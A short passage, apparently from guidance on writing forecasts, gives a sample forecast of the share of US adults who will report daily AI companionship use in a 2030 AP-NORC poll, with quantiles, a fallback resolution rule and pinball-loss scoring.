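A forecast that follows the list might read: "In the last 2030 AP-NORC poll of at least 1,000 US adults to include the question 'About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for each of the following?' with companionship as one of the uses, 11% will say they use AI for companionship about once a day or more often. There is a 25% chance the figure will be below 6% and a 25% chance it will be above 17%. If AP-NORC doesn't ask the question that year, an independent pollster will ask it, with the same answer options, of at least 1,000 randomly recruited US adults. The forecast's average pinball loss will be compared with that of a no-change forecast of 6%."
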